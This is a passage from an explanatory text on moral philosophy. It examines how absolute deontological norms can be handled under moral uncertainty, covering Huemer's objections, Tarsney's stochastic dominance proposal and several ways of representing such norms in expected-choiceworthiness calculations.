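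Some deontologists, who believe in duties that do not depend on consequences, reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each person faces. Each skier has a 0.08 chance of being wrongly killed, so on this view both shots are permissible. Huemer objects that this would favour exposing many people to risks just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the larger group was then certain to suffer.

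The same problem affects goods that supposedly outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. Huemer imagines a donor who believes this about artistic masterpieces. She can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. Each artist's probability of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. Supporting either artist would be a mistake, but supporting both would be right, because the combined probability of a masterpiece is above the threshold.

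### Tarsney's proposal

Tarsney tries to justify the threshold using stochastic dominance, which compares how likely options are to reach each level of choiceworthiness. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some level. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational whatever one's attitude to risk. The comparison also works when expected scores are infinite, because it doesn't use them.

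In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. He cannot reach her to ask.

| Option | He promised | He did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia | +∞ | 5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | 20 |

If the probability that he promised is 0.5, each option has a 0.5 chance of scoring at least 20. But helping is certain to score at least 5, and only helping can score +∞, so helping dominates. If the probability is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of scoring at least 20, compared with 0.49 for helping, so neither option dominates. The threshold of 0.5 therefore follows from a general principle of rationality. It can be lower if he is unsure whether he would enjoy the game. For example, if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose, in which case the game scores −10, he should help when the probability of a promise is at least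 0.4.

Tarsney notes that the threshold of 0.5 matches probabiliorism, the old Catholic view that a permissive opinion must be more probable than its rival. But the threshold is the same for a white lie as for a killing, and it seems much too lax if it lets a judge convict a defendant who she thinks has a 0.49 chance of being innocent. Tarsney answers that stochastic dominance sets only a minimum standard, to which deontologists can add stricter principles.

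The threshold also depends on giving obedience the highest possible score. In the confidentiality case, silence scores 0 on D. If disclosure scores −∞ on D, silence still does not dominate it, even at a credence of 0.99 in D, because disclosure has a 0.01 chance of scoring 10. The threshold would be 0.5 only if silence scored +∞ on D. Tarsney reports that if the agent is also uncertain about other things that affect the value of all her options, an infinite penalty for violations is enough by itself, and the threshold can be much lower.

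For the skiers, Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately. A marksman who can shoot either skier independently faces two choices, even if he carries out both with one bullet, so he may kill both. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a risk of 0.15, and shooting is wrong. He may therefore kill both only if he could also have killed just one, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive.

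Tarsney thinks absolutists cannot avoid some drawback of this kind, and argues for this with a series of cases. It seems permissible to run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, it seems permissible to do this 1,000 times for different people, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996 per cent. It should not matter whether the agent takes these risks by pressing 1,000 buttons or one. It also should not matter if she learns that exactly ten innocent people will die, or learns their names. But by then she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the best step for absolutists to reject is the one from 1,000 separate choices to a single choice. That step changes neither the risks nor the people who bear them, so the argument is strong evidence against absolute norms of this kind.

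### Representing a norm that admits no trade-off

A Bayesian calculation can include a norm that its supporters consider absolute, but each way of representing it changes what the norm requires under uncertainty:

| Representation | Rule | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical ordering | Minimise the probability of a violation, and consider everything else only to break ties | The smallest difference in risk overrides any benefit |
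| Constraint | Exclude options whose probability of a violation is above t, then apply MEC | Risks below t count for nothing |
| Large finite cost | Give a violation a score such as −3,000 and apply MEC | A large enough benefit justifies a violation |

Lexical ordering avoids infinite arithmetic but is still fanatical. Under this ordering, an adviser with a credence of 0.001 in D should stay silent even if disclosure would save a city. If another theory, with a credence of 0.002, absolutely required disclosure, the adviser should disclose, and the theories sharing the remaining 0.997 would have no influence. A constraint lets finite considerations matter but has the same problems as thresholds.

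A finite penalty for violating the norm handles the skier case best. If saving ten lives outweighs a 0.08 chance of killing an innocent person, shooting one skier is worthwhile and shooting both is worth exactly twice as much, however many bullets it takes. But the norm is then no longer absolute. With a credence of 0.6 in W and a score of −3,000 on D, the adviser should disclose if the benefit on W is more than 0.4 × 3,000 / 0.6 = 2,000 points.

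The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep a norm absolute with finite numbers by limiting the total value of everything that might outweigh it. Suppose that on some theory, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. No number of lives then justifies killing someone who is certainly innocent, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of just under 10 per cent. The drawback is that each additional life counts for less. If saving n lives is worth 100n / (n + 10), saving ten is worth 50 and saving twenty about 67. Suppose two skiers each endanger ten different people, and each skier has a 0.04 chance of being innocent, so each shot has an expected loss of 40. Shooting one skier is worthwhile, but shooting the second is not, because saving the second ten people adds only about 17.

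This method keeps the norm absolute only for someone who is certain of the theory. Under MEC, an adviser who also has some credence in W should break the norm if the benefit according to W is large enough, because W sets no limit on the value of welfare. A constraint would prevent this only if the credence in the norm is above t, while lexical ordering would prevent it at any credence above zero.
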